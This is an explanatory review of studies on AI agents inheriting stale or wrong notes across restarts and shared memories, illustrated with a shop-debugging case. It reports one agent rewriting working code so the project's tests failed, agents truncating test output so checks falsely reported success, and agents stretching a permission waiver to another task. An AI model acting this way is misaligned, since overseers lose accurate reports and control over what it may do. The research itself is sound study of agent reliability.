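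In a smaller test with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 32 pieces of neutral text of the same length did no harm, so the repetition itself wasn't the problem. Stale notes lowered the model's score by 15 points when they came last, but when they came first, it scored 14 points higher than with the evidence alone.

The last column matters most for a restarted agent. Without the corrected note, every model Hu and Ramachandran tested followed the stale one, including the two larger models that had ignored it before. Those two could answer more than 80% of the questions from the evidence alone, so they could have caught the error. They had resisted the stale note by comparing it with the corrected one, and without the corrected note they didn't check the stale one against the purchases.

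The line about the cache also has no corrected note beside it. But a progress file would rarely repeat a claim 32 times, and Hu and Ramachandran don't report the effect of a single stale note. The models they tested are also far weaker than those that run most agents. Greater size doesn't fully protect a model, though. Llama 3.1 8B resisted stale notes on counting tasks but lost 14 points on harder sums, so a model may rely more on a note when the answer is difficult to work out.

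Curated handoffs did best, averaging 94.8% across the four smaller models, compared with 73.7% for the full history. They also beat the full history by 10 and 7 points on two sets of real questions. These gains are an upper limit, because the researchers used the right answers to choose the notes. Someone curating the shop's notes would probably keep the line about the cache, since nobody knows it is wrong.

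### A lesson from bad luck

Frontier models do better at this, but not all of them. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 models in October 2026. The agent in each test had two interchangeable tools for a routine job such as sending invoices, and a log showed that one was more reliable. In a sample case, the better tool succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. In a scripted run, the agent chose the better tool, but a temporary fault made the run fail. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, following instructions adapted from ReasoningBank, a published method for giving agents a memory. A fresh instance of the same model read the log, a report of the failed run and the lesson, and picked a tool for the next run.

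If the better tool has succeeded in 202 of 240 runs, one more failure should hardly matter, because it lowers the tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still well above the other tool's 60.4%.

The fresh instances nevertheless picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% both when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson and when the model had written the lesson from a successful run. All the instances had the same log and the same report of the failure, so the difference in rates came from the lesson.

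The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never picked the worse tool after reading these lessons. The lessons raised the rate of picking it by about 5 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 3 for GPT-6 Luna. The other six models account for most of the effect. The table shows how often they picked the worse tool, including after reading lessons written under two revised instructions.

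| Model | Lesson, original instruction | Lesson, "judge the decision" | Lesson, same instruction for any outcome | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
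| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Originally, the writer received different instructions after successes and failures. After a failure, it was asked why the run had failed and how to prevent it, which encourages the writer to find a fault even when the cause was only bad luck. One revision added three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. The other used the same instruction after every run and let the writer conclude that nothing needed to change. Both lowered the average, though Mistral Large 4 hardly improved. Nakayashiki tested the revisions only on chance failures, so they might also lead a writer to dismiss a real tool fault as bad luck.

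Each model read lessons it had written itself, so the strong results could come from better writing or more careful reading. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)", which would not mislead anyone.

Some choices of the worse tool may have been reasonable. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in the half of cases where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. It was 18.1 points where the log had no such statement and a careful reader might suspect that the fault was still there.

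In three lessons that Nakayashiki prints, the writer recommended switching tools after an error during a run, but the reader switched before the next run began. The agents that inherited permission notes made a similar mistake when they applied a waiver for one chore to a different task. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never obeyed a planted note that simply ordered them to use the worse tool, yet both followed lessons that came with an explanation, so an operator who tested them only with crude false orders would have missed the problem.

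### Noticing that a note is out of date

In both of these experiments, the evidence directly answers the question the agent has to decide, but often the connection is less direct. A typical case in *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second remark doesn't explicitly contradict the first, but an assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes.

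They wrote 400 such cases and placed both remarks in long conversations. In half of the cases, the new remark was about the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives. In the other half, it changed something the old fact depended on, as the broken leg does. Each model then received three kinds of request about every case.

| Request | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, dependent fact | GPT-5.4, same fact | GPT-5.4, dependent fact |
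|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
| Plan this week's commute | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |
| The user cycles daily, so plan the bike's maintenance | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models tested, at 55.2% overall. It usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it, but often went along with a request that took the fact for granted. An operator who writes "the cache is ruled out, so find the real cause" is making the kind of request the models handled worst. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

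Special memory software didn't reliably help. One system, LightMem, retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the requests that assumed the old fact, but the model still failed 99% of those. Chao and colleagues had more success with a prototype that determines which older entries still hold whenever new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

An agent can point out a conflict and still follow the outdated text. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small software projects whose instruction file specified one convention, such as a plain print command for status messages, while all the existing code used another, such as a logging system. The agents then had to add a feature. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but 86% of its choices in those runs still matched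 the file. Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 of 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those 20 this made the project's own tests fail.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the software presenting the instruction file as an instruction and the code as the output of a tool. Training teaches models to rank instructions above tool output so that hidden text in a web page can't take control of them. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instructions telling the agent to follow the existing code in such conflicts, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

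If the software pastes the notes into the standing instructions, a fresh instance may treat them as orders. This complicates the argument that fresh instances are more critical of notes because notes count as outside text. It is less clear that the agents were wrong to follow the file, since a team might want new code to use a new convention. An operator also has to decide which source to trust before writing a rule about it. In the shop, a rule to believe the settings file over the notes would reinforce the mistake, since the file has the cache switched off.

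### When checking costs something

Most agents inherit more notes than they can check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories about a business with declining results and let them open the source records for two before choosing what to do. One memory described a discount that had lost customers, and it ended with a ban on using the discount again. A later record had lifted the ban, and an agent that opened the memory's source would also see that record.

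Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI opened this record in 20% of episodes in one run and 23% in another. Choosing two of the six records at random would have reached it a third of the time. When Nakayashiki removed only the ban from the memory, the models opened the record 67% and 73% of the time. They apparently had less reason to look when the memory seemed to settle the matter. A note like "The cache is ruled out" also presents a question as settled.

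The agents still obeyed the outdated ban in about three quarters of episodes. But they acted on the correction in all 69 episodes where their own lookups reached the later record. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to show them the record, the number of decisions that matched it rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. For ten models from other developers, the number rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

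With four lookups instead of two, the agents opened the record 89% of the time, more often than chance. So they were willing to open it but gave it low priority. That may be a sensible policy if most bans in an agent's notes are still in force. The experiment can't show whether it is, because Nakayashiki decided when the ban was out of date and doesn't estimate how often bans go out of date in practice.

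*Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, by Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), suggests that a model may identify when a check is needed but not carry it out. In 18 of its test cases, the right response was to check an outside source. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the label "verify" in 89% of them but chose the tool for checking a source in only 56%. For two small open models, the rate fell from around 70% with the label to 6% with the tool. The label and tool versions also had different instructions, which may explain part of the drop.

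Sometimes an agent checks a note by using it. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real instructions that had become outdated. One gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents ran that command in 78 of 80 runs, found that it failed, and searched for the right folder. They fixed the bug in nearly every run, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two extra actions.

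The failure was easy to miss, though, because the agents shortened the command's output in a way that made the computer report success even though no tests had run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the repair tested nothing. No agent corrected the instruction file in any run, so the next session would start with the same bad command.

When an agent follows a bad command in its old notes, the odd result can alert it to the mistake. But if a note wrongly says "the cache is ruled out", the agent won't check the cache, and it may spend a day investigating other possible causes without any sign that the note was wrong.

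### Telling the reader what to check

A general warning does little. A notice of an update barely helped in the calendar and mail experiments, and Nakayashiki's experiment with the outdated ban had a similar result. Neither adding the date of the latest record to each memory nor a rule to check the oldest memories first led agents to the memory that mattered.

A more specific rule did work. Nakayashiki told agents to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of the options they were considering. With two lookups, they opened the right record in 99.7% of episodes, and the number of decisions that matched it rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. An operator could use this rule without knowing which memory is out of date. For the shop, a similar rule would be to check the notes that exclude a possible cause before those that suggest one. But Nakayashiki tested the rule on a single set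 of memories, where the outdated ban applied to the most tempting option. With dozens of bans, or an outdated note of another kind, the rule might not lead the agent to the right one.

An operator or an earlier instance could also mark a particular note for checking. Nakayashiki (2026) found in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* that the wording of such a mark can greatly affect whether an agent follows it. Agents could open one record, and a line in their notes indicated which to check first. Claude Opus 5 followed the line in none of 40 runs when it contained only the record's identifier. It did so in all 40 when the line instead described a record that could overturn a plan the agent wasn't pursuing, but in only 2 of 40 when the identifier came after that description.

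The GPT-5.6 models followed both the bare identifier and the description. Across nine models from a wider range of developers, the description's advantage was small enough that it could be due to chance. Nakayashiki doesn't claim to know why the wording had these effects. An operator who relies on lines such as "verify this first" should therefore test them on the model in use, and again after changing models.

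### Forming a view before reading the note

The software could also hold the note back until the agent has investigated for itself. Guangjun Liu tried this in *The Civilization Framework* (2026) with Claude Opus 5 on 53 factual questions. In some conditions, the model received a wrong answer presented as another agent's conclusion. The answer was always a near miss, such as the date of a publication instead of the date of the event it described.

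When the model could search the web, open pages and run code, it adopted the wrong answer only 4.2% of the time. When it could only search, the order mattered.

| What the model received (search only) | Adopted the wrong answer | Answered correctly | Average stated confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | 0% | 32.5% | 46 |
| Wrong claim first | 54.2% | 34.0% | 69 |
| Wrong claim first, labelled as unverified | 49.5% | 33.5% | 64 |
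| Wrong claim after its own answer | 31.6% | 37.8% | 63 |

The model was less likely to adopt the claim when it answered first. The label, which told the model to treat the claim as a hypothesis to test, made little difference. Bronder's extra fields marking a record as unchecked had just as little effect.

The wrong claim didn't make the model less accurate, as the second column shows. Without the claim, the model failed to find the right answer two thirds of the time anyway. The claim mostly replaced other failures, but it also made the model much more confident. When the claim was right, the model answered correctly 99.5% of the time. With such limited tools, trusting the other agent would therefore improve the model's accuracy if the agent's claims were even occasionally right, though an operator who relied on the model's stated confidence would find the errors harder to spot.

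An agent that investigates everything before reading its notes loses most of the time they were meant to save, so holding notes back makes more sense for a few important conclusions than for a whole progress file. The evidence for doing so is also preliminary. It comes from one model, the instructions differed in length between the compared conditions, and the model exceeded its search limit more often than Liu's registered plan allowed. Liu therefore presents all the results as exploratory.

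A web search experiment in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) supports the broader point that order matters most when the reader has to fetch the evidence. Ten models chose between a right and a wrong answer. Changing which answer's document came first clearly affected nine of them when they had to open the documents themselves, but had a detectable effect on only one when they received every document in full.

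When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it also opened the right document, but did so in 43% of the trials where it didn't. Since the model chose what to open, it may have opened more documents on questions where it already had doubts. Still, the result resembles the one with the outdated ban, where agents that reached the correction always acted on it.

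### When only the note is left

If the software hasn't kept the record, the new instance can't find out how the earlier one reached its conclusion. It can repeat the test if the thing tested still exists, as the shop's server does. A conclusion about a passing event, such as what a customer said on the phone, may be impossible to check.

The experiments barely test this situation, because nearly all of them preserve the evidence so that researchers can score the agent. Liu's search-only condition comes closest, since the model had some means of checking the claim but usually not enough. It adopted the claim about half the time and became more confident. In the relay of text-based worlds, agents could test their notes by playing, but still repeated a wrong statement far more often than they corrected it.

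Whether a repeat is worthwhile depends on the chance that the note is wrong (p), the chance that the test would reveal the error (d), the time lost if the error stays (L) and the time the test takes (c). The agent should run the test if

p × d × L > c

Suppose a test of the cache takes 5 minutes, has a 50% chance of exposing a mistake in the note, and could save an 8-hour working day. The test is worth running if the chance that the note is wrong is above 5/(0.5 × 480), or about 2%. Reading the settings file is quicker but never worthwhile, because the file shows the cache as off whether the note is right or wrong.

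A note that contains only a verdict gives the reader almost no basis for estimating p or d. Describing the test would help with both, and including the command to repeat it could reduce c.

### What would change the answer

On present evidence, a fresh instance is likely to correct a bad note if a correction appears next to it, if following it fails visibly, or if a specific instruction directs the instance to it. Otherwise the outcome depends heavily on the model, and the best models in *Lessons from Luck* made no errors of this kind. None of the three conditions applies to the line about the cache.

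No experiment described here directly tests that kind of line. A suitable one would give current frontier models long debugging tasks, with notes that earlier instances wrote during real work. Some notes would wrongly exclude the true cause, and others would correctly exclude a false one. The readers would have access to the log and the running system but would be told only to continue the job. The researchers would count how often the readers reopened each kind of exclusion before running out of other ideas.

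If the readers reopened wrong exclusions much more often than right ones, they would be judging the notes as a good new colleague does, and this would remove most of the worry about those models inheriting errors. If they reopened both kinds equally often, they would be checking at random or out of general caution, and an operator would have to run many useless tests to catch each mistake. If they rarely reopened either, the next step would be to show them the relevant part of the log without waiting for them to ask for it. If they still left the wrong exclusions in place, they would be failing to recognise the flawed test, and more checking by the same model wouldn't help.

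## What happens to an error over many restarts

If an agent restarts fifty times, fifty instances get a chance to notice a bad note. But each instance also writes notes and may repeat the error in its own words, so the next instance finds one more entry consistent with it.

Whether an error dies out depends on how readers respond to seeing it repeated in the notes. In Liu's relay of text-based worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's agents repeated a wrong statement 60% of the time. If that rate were the same at every handoff, only about 8% of wrong statements would survive five handoffs (0.6⁵), and restarting would slowly remove errors from the notes. But a reader may trust a statement more after seeing it in several entries, which would make an error harder to remove once it had survived the first few handoffs.

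### Two early mistakes can mislead everyone who follows

Errors can become fixed in this way even if every reader reasons well. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently showed this for people who make the same decision one after another. Each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people decided. At some point it becomes reasonable to ignore one's own evidence and copy the others, which Bikhchandani and colleagues call an *informational cascade*.

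Suppose several instances, one after another, have to decide whether the cache is causing the wrong prices in the online shop. At the start, yes and no are equally likely. Each instance runs a quick test that gives the right answer two times in three, reads the earlier conclusions but not the tests behind them, and adds its own conclusion to the notes.

1. The first instance has only its own test, so it records that result.
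2. The second instance can work out what the first test showed. If its own test agrees, it records the same conclusion. If not, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume it goes with its own test.
3. Suppose the first two instances both wrote "not the cache" and the third instance's test points to the cache. Each test favours its result by 2 to 1. Two tests against one give odds of (2 × 2) to 2, or 2 to 1, that the earlier instances are right. The third instance should therefore write "not the cache", against its own evidence.
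4. The fourth instance learns nothing from the third entry, because the third instance would have written it whatever its test had shown. The fourth is in the same position as the third and does the same, and so does every later instance.

The first two instances are both wrong one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3) and both right four times in nine. The rest of the time they disagree, their entries cancel out, and the next two instances start again. In the long run, the notes settle on the wrong answer in (1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or 20%, of cases. Bikhchandani and colleagues break ties with a coin toss instead, which raises the figure to about 29%.

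A single test is wrong 33% of the time, so reading the earlier conclusions does help, but the improvement soon stops. The hundredth instance is no more likely to be right than the first to join the cascade. Banerjee points out that the outcome is inefficient even though each person acts sensibly. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), describes cascades as a complete blockage of learning.

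The remedy is for every instance to record what its test showed, even when it concludes the opposite, so that the evidence keeps accumulating. With 21 recorded tests, the majority is wrong only 5.6% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues make the same comparison in general terms. When people can see their predecessors' evidence, a long enough run of contrary results eventually changes their behaviour, but when they can see only actions, a cascade never reverses by itself.

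A cascade is also easy to break with outside evidence, because so little evidence supports it. Fifty entries that read "not the cache" may rest on two tests, which together give odds of 4 to 1. One contrary test that is right nine times in ten gives odds of 9 to 1 and should outweigh all fifty. But a reader that doesn't know this, and counts the entries as fifty separate tests, will dismiss the better result.

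### Copies of one model make a cascade more likely

The theory assumes that people's errors are independent, but the errors of copies of one model are not. With an error correlation of 0.6, which is within the range Zhang and Martinez measured for repeated judgements, the first two tests would both be wrong 24% of the time instead of 11%.

Recording the results also helps less when the tests share a flaw. If no instance restarts the server, the notes will list the same wrong result many times.

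Agents may also be less diligent than the people in the theory, who at least consider their own evidence. If an instance trusts the old note without checking it and writes "with the cache ruled out, I checked the database", the notes then contain two entries that rest on the same test, and the cascade has in effect begun with the first reader.

### A store that an agent reads and adds to

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a language model repeatedly reads its own earlier answers. The researchers, a different team from the one behind *The Self-Correction Illusion*, invented companies and gave each a figure, such as third-quarter revenue of 28.35 million. A false record differed in one digit, such as 28.36 million. Because the companies don't exist, a model can't know the figures from training.

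A typical run starts with a store of ten records, nine of them false. At each step, the software picks eight records at random, shows them to the model, asks for the figure and adds the model's answer to the store. It never deletes anything, so after 150 steps the store holds 160 records. The instructions contain no warning about errors.

The *false share* is the number of false records divided by the total. Each answer adds one record. If five of ten records are false, a right answer makes the false share 5/11 (45%) and a wrong one makes it 6/11 (55%). On average, the false share rises when the model's error rate is above the current share and falls when the error rate is below it.

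The probability that the model gives a wrong answer depends on how many of the eight records it has just read are false. This relationship is the *copy function*. The table shows part of it for five open models, along with the share of each model's 44 runs that ended with at least half of the records false. Chen and colleagues call such runs "captured".

| Model | 4 of 8 records false | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Captured runs |
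|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 68% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 73% |
| Ministral 8B | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Most of these models are good at resisting a false majority. When six of the eight records were false, Gemma still gave the right figure 90% of the time. But every model's accuracy collapsed when at most one of the eight records was true.

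Whether a rare error spreads also depends on how often the model copies it. Suppose one record in 100 is false and the model reads eight at random. The false record is among them 8% of the time. If the model then copies it with probability g, the next answer is wrong with probability 0.08 × g. The error spreads if this is more than the current false share of 0.01, so g must be more than 1/8, or 12.5%. In general, the threshold for g is one divided by the number of records the model reads.

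The threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs with real facts. This is weaker support than it seems, because Chen and colleagues measured the copy rate in those same runs. Also, only about 19 of the 360 ended mostly false, so always predicting a fall would have done well too.

The copy function as a whole is better supported. Chen and colleagues replaced each model with a simple program that followed the model's measured copy function, and the program's capture rates were within 9 percentage points of the model's own.

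### Why the average misleads

Of Gemma's 44 runs, the two below ended with the lowest and highest shares of false records. Both began with nine false records out of ten, and in both the first reading contained seven false records and one true one.

| Answers so far | Records in store | False records, run A | False records, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 9 (90%) |
| 1 | 11 | 9 (82%) | 10 (91%) |
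| 2 | 12 | 9 (75%) | 11 (92%) |
| 3 | 13 | 10 (77%) | 12 (92%) |
| 4 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 13 (93%) |
| 21 | 31 | 10 (32%) | 30 (97%) |
| 150 | 160 | 11 (7%) | 159 (99%) |

Gemma's first answer was right in run A and wrong in run B. Each right answer made the next one more likely to be right, and each wrong answer made it less likely. Run A ended with 148 right answers out of 150, and run B with none. Only the original true record, which the store never deletes, kept the share of false records in run B from reaching 100%.

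Most runs ended near one extreme or the other. Of 220 runs across the five models, 39 ended with a false share of about 31% or less, 173 with 51% or more, and only 8 in between. The average false share was 79%, but just 18 runs finished within 10 percentage points of it. The average was even less informative when Gemma started with only one false record in ten. It was 46%, but half of those 20 runs ended mostly true, half ended mostly false, and none ended between 31% and 51%.

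That last experiment is probably the closest to an agent's notes, where most entries are right and a few are wrong. One false record in ten was enough to take over the store half the time. Gemma copied a single false record only 3% of the time on average, well below the threshold, so the rate probably varies a lot between invented companies.

The split between nearly clean and nearly all-wrong notes depends on the model copying an error more often the more it sees that error. Chen and colleagues also ran a scripted agent that gave a wrong answer 30% of the time regardless of what it read, and all 400 of its runs ended between 23% and 43% false. As in the calculation from Liu's relay, a constant error rate produces moderately unreliable notes every time rather than a split.

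An operator who tests a memory system a few times and averages the results could therefore get the wrong impression. Chen and colleagues had this problem themselves. Their first 15 runs used three invented companies, and 7 of those runs were captured, including none of the 3 with Gemma. On 44 new companies, Gemma's capture rate was 68%. Across the larger set of runs, the choice of company explained about 58% of the variation in the final false share, and the choice of model explained only 6%.

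In 12 of the first 15 runs, the early rise or fall in the false share matched the final outcome. Chen and colleagues tested several explanations for this and rejected them all.

They also predicted that more capable models would be captured less than half the time. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was captured in all 20 of its runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. Neither model is close to today's frontier, so the experiment doesn't show how current models would do. It does show that the problem isn't limited to very small models.

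### Early checks, majority rules and source labels

Chen and colleagues then tried to prevent capture. In one experiment, the software replaced the model's answer with the correct one at some of the 150 steps, as if someone had checked the figure. They compared doing this at the start, at regular intervals and at the end. The table shows the share of the 15 runs in each case that were captured.

| When the checks happened | 15 checks | 45 checks |
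|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 7% |
| At regular intervals | 33% | 20% |
| At the end | 40% | 47% |
| Never | 47% | 47% |

The same number of checks did much more good at the start than at the end, where forty-five checks were no better than none. A single run changes a figure by almost 7 percentage points, so the individual figures are rough, but the schedules ranked in the same order in a repeat with 220 runs each.

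An early check helps more than a late one partly because the store is still small. Adding 15 true records to a store with 9 false records out of 10 lowers the false share from 90% to 36% (9/25), but adding them to a store with 131 false records out of 145 lowers it only from 90% to 82% (131/160). An early check also improves what the model reads at every later step.

In the shop, the best time to test the line about the cache is therefore soon after it appears, before other notes are based on it. A review at the end of the project would have to find and correct all of those notes too. This extrapolates from invented revenue figures, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them.

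In another experiment, a new answer was added to the store only if it agreed with the majority of the records the model had just read. This rule helped or made no difference for all five models when the store started mostly true, but it made things worse for all five when the store started mostly false, because it let in the false figure and kept out corrections. In a follow-up with three models, the average share of false records at the end was 73%, 75% and 93% without the rule, and over 99% for all three with it.

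The rule removed the better models' one advantage, their ability to give the right answer against a false majority. Chen and colleagues caution that the rule was very simple and that real memory systems often consider more than agreement. The same danger exists wherever software treats consistency with old notes as a sign of truth. If an instance finally restarted the shop's server and found that the cache was the cause, its finding would contradict everything in the file.

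In another test, 90% of the records were false. When asked once, four models gave the right figure 13% to 23% of the time. When the software asked eight times, each time with a new random selection of records, at least one answer was right for 63% to 75% of the items. The true figure was still in the store, and the varying answers would have given an operator a reason to check, as disagreement between copies of an agent would.

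Chen and colleagues labeled each record with its origin. They expected this to reduce capture when most of the stored records were false, but it did so in only two of the five models. The copy rate fell sharply in some models, in one case from 80% to 22%, but rose in another from 31% to 58%. A separate test compared accurate, misleading and scrambled labels. The false share was lowest with accurate labels and highest with misleading ones. Scrambled labels, which carried no information, gave results closer to those of the misleading labels than the accurate ones.

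The label "Written by an earlier instance" doesn't help a reader judge whether a note is true, because instances write both true and false notes. A more useful label is "The server was not restarted before this test", which is directly relevant to whether the conclusion is true.

### Real facts and other ways of choosing records

Capture was much rarer when the records were about real facts. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the capitals of 36 real places, using Granite and Ministral. When nine in ten of the starting records were false, about 17% of the 360 runs were captured, compared with 76% for the same two models with invented companies.

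The models' own knowledge seems to have made them less likely to repeat false answers. When every record they read was false, they repeated the false answer 100% of the time for the invented figures, 71% for the capitals they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best.

An agent's notes are mostly closer to the invented figures, because no model knows from training whether, for example, somebody restarted the shop's server last Tuesday. But a working agent can look things up or run a test, while the models in this experiment could only read the store and answer. The experiment therefore shows the worst case, in which agents rely entirely on their notes.

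How the software chooses records also affects the outcome. Most real systems pick the records that best match the question instead of picking at random. When Chen and colleagues selected records this way from a mostly true store, the share of captured runs fell from 53% to 3%. With a mostly false store, it rose from about 90% to 100%. The software kept returning the same eight records, so the model never got a lucky or unlucky selection that could reverse the trend, and the store stayed near the extreme where it began.

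This is reassuring for an agent whose notes are mostly right, but it makes a bad set of notes even harder to fix. Matching couldn't separate true records from false ones because the question contained nothing about the disputed digit. A question such as "what do we know about the cache?" would also match a right note and a wrong one equally well.

The store differs from ordinary practice mainly in that it never deletes anything. Most agents keep a progress file that they can rewrite, so an instance that discovers an error can remove it, but it can also remove a note that is true.

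### The notebook that lost a fact

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested assistants over 50 sessions of simulated conversation. In one setup, the model keeps a notebook. After each session, it reads the notebook and the latest conversation, then adds, rewrites or deletes notes. The instructions include a warning that the conversations will be gone and the assistant will have only the notebook.

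In one case, the user said in session 4 that they were loyal to VelvetEssence, an invented cosmetics brand. The user never mentioned it again and never switched brands. GPT-4o-mini kept the notebook, and the researchers asked it at intervals which cosmetics brand the user liked.

By session 8, the notebook described VelvetEssence as the user's "preferred store" for skincare, but the assistant still gave the right answer. By session 12, the notebook also contained a note that the user's neighbour loved a brand called MoonAura. This was now the only note that mentioned cosmetics, and the assistant answered "MoonAura". The fact about VelvetEssence was still in the notebook, but the change from "brand" to "store" had made it hard to recognise.

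After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left 5. When asked again, the assistant said it had no information. The notebook then filled with notes from later sessions, which mentioned only other people's favourite brands. From session 40 onwards, the assistant answered "LushLuxe", which was a former roommate's favourite.

In rewriting its notes, the assistant first made the fact vaguer, then left it out and filled the gap with something similar. Nobody had given it false information or contradicted the original fact. A later instance that read only the notebook could not tell that anything was missing.

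GPT-6 Luna lost the same fact in a different setup, where it rewrote one running summary after each session. The line about VelvetEssence moved towards the end of the text as the summary grew. When the summary exceeded its length limit, the software cut off the end. GPT-6 Luna usually declined to answer after that, which is easier to notice than a wrong brand.

Newer models are much better at keeping a notebook. The table shows the share of facts missing from the notebook after 50 sessions, and how often the assistant gave an outdated value when using either the notebook or a searchable store of the full conversations.

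| Model | Facts missing from notebook | Outdated answers, notebook | Outdated answers, full store |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9% | 6% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 8% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 56% |

The full store never lost a fact, but it also kept outdated values. Searches often returned these instead of the current one, so the assistant gave an old value more than half the time. With a capable model, the notebook did far better on facts that had changed and lost little information.

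These conversations stated each fact openly, so the model only had to copy it down and keep it. The line about the cache is a conclusion from a flawed test, and a model that keeps its notebook perfectly would preserve it along with the true ones. Changing models partway through a project adds another risk. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained the notes at session 30, most memories that the new model rewrote moved towards its usual level, whether that was better or worse.

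## How parallel copies damage a shared memory

When an agent restarts, one instance finishes before the next begins. A note may be wrong when an instance reads it, but it won't change while the instance is working unless a person or another program edits the file. But if five parallel copies of the shop's agent share one progress file, any of them can change it while the other four still rely on what they read earlier.

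Databases have long had the same problem, and *TOKI* (2026) applies the standard database names for several of these failures to agents' memories. But agents leave a much longer gap between reading and writing. Khan (2026) points out in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* that a model can spend seconds or minutes generating text in between. Suppose the other forks together change a file once every ten minutes on average, at random times. A program that takes 5 milliseconds between reading and writing has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of missing a change, while a fork that takes five minutes has a 39% chance (1 − e^−0.5).

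### Lost updates

Two copies of an agent read "budget left: 100" in their shared notes. One spends 30 and writes 70. The other, still working from 100, spends 40 and writes 60. The notes now show 60, but only 30 is left. Both copies subtracted correctly, and neither got an error message. If a third copy trusts the notes and spends 50, the project will be 20 over budget.

Forks can lose text in the same way. One fork notices that the shop's server started before the settings changed, and adds a line about it. Another fork, which had opened the file earlier, then saves its own version and erases that line. A later reader has no sign that the line ever existed.

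Letta, a system that gives agents long-term memory, lets several agents share one block of text. Khan connected four agents to a block that contained a plan, then asked them all at once to read it and add their next step. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error, the same number that would be lost if only one write per round survived. Letta's documentation warns that simultaneous edits can lose updates.

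An update can be lost even when no two agents write at the same time. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, users could see a to-do list during a run, but it vanished at the end because a later step with nothing to add had overwritten it with an empty value.

*S-Bus* (Khan, May 2026) reports the simplest case, in which four agents wrote to one key (a named entry in a shared store) and silently overwrote each other in 20 of 20 trials. The details of these trials are unclear because the paper gives the result in one sentence and refers to a section about a different test, in which the agents kept to separate entries and never collided. The result is still unsurprising, because if four agents start from the same version and the store keeps only the last write, three lose their work. In another S-Bus experiment, four agents made 40 contributions per trial and exactly 10 survived.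 Khan treats that figure as a check that the software followed its rules, not as a discovery about agents.

### Stale reads

In a *stale read*, a fork acts on a line that another fork has changed since the first one read it. At ten o'clock, fork A reads "the cache is ruled out" and starts rewriting the code that fetches prices from the database. Five minutes later, fork B discovers that nobody restarted the server before the cache test, and corrects the line. Fork A finishes its unnecessary rewrite at half past ten. It couldn't have found the correction at ten because fork B hadn't written it yet.

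Khan gives an invented example with a more expensive result. A booking agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it drafts the reservation, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th.

Stale reads can be very common when agents work closely together. In one S-Bus experiment, four agents designed a data pipeline, each writing one part and reading all four. With the system's check switched off, 590 of 639 writes (92%) were made after at least one entry had changed since the agent read it. The rate was high because Khan had all four agents write at once. The experiment didn't measure whether the designs were worse as a result.

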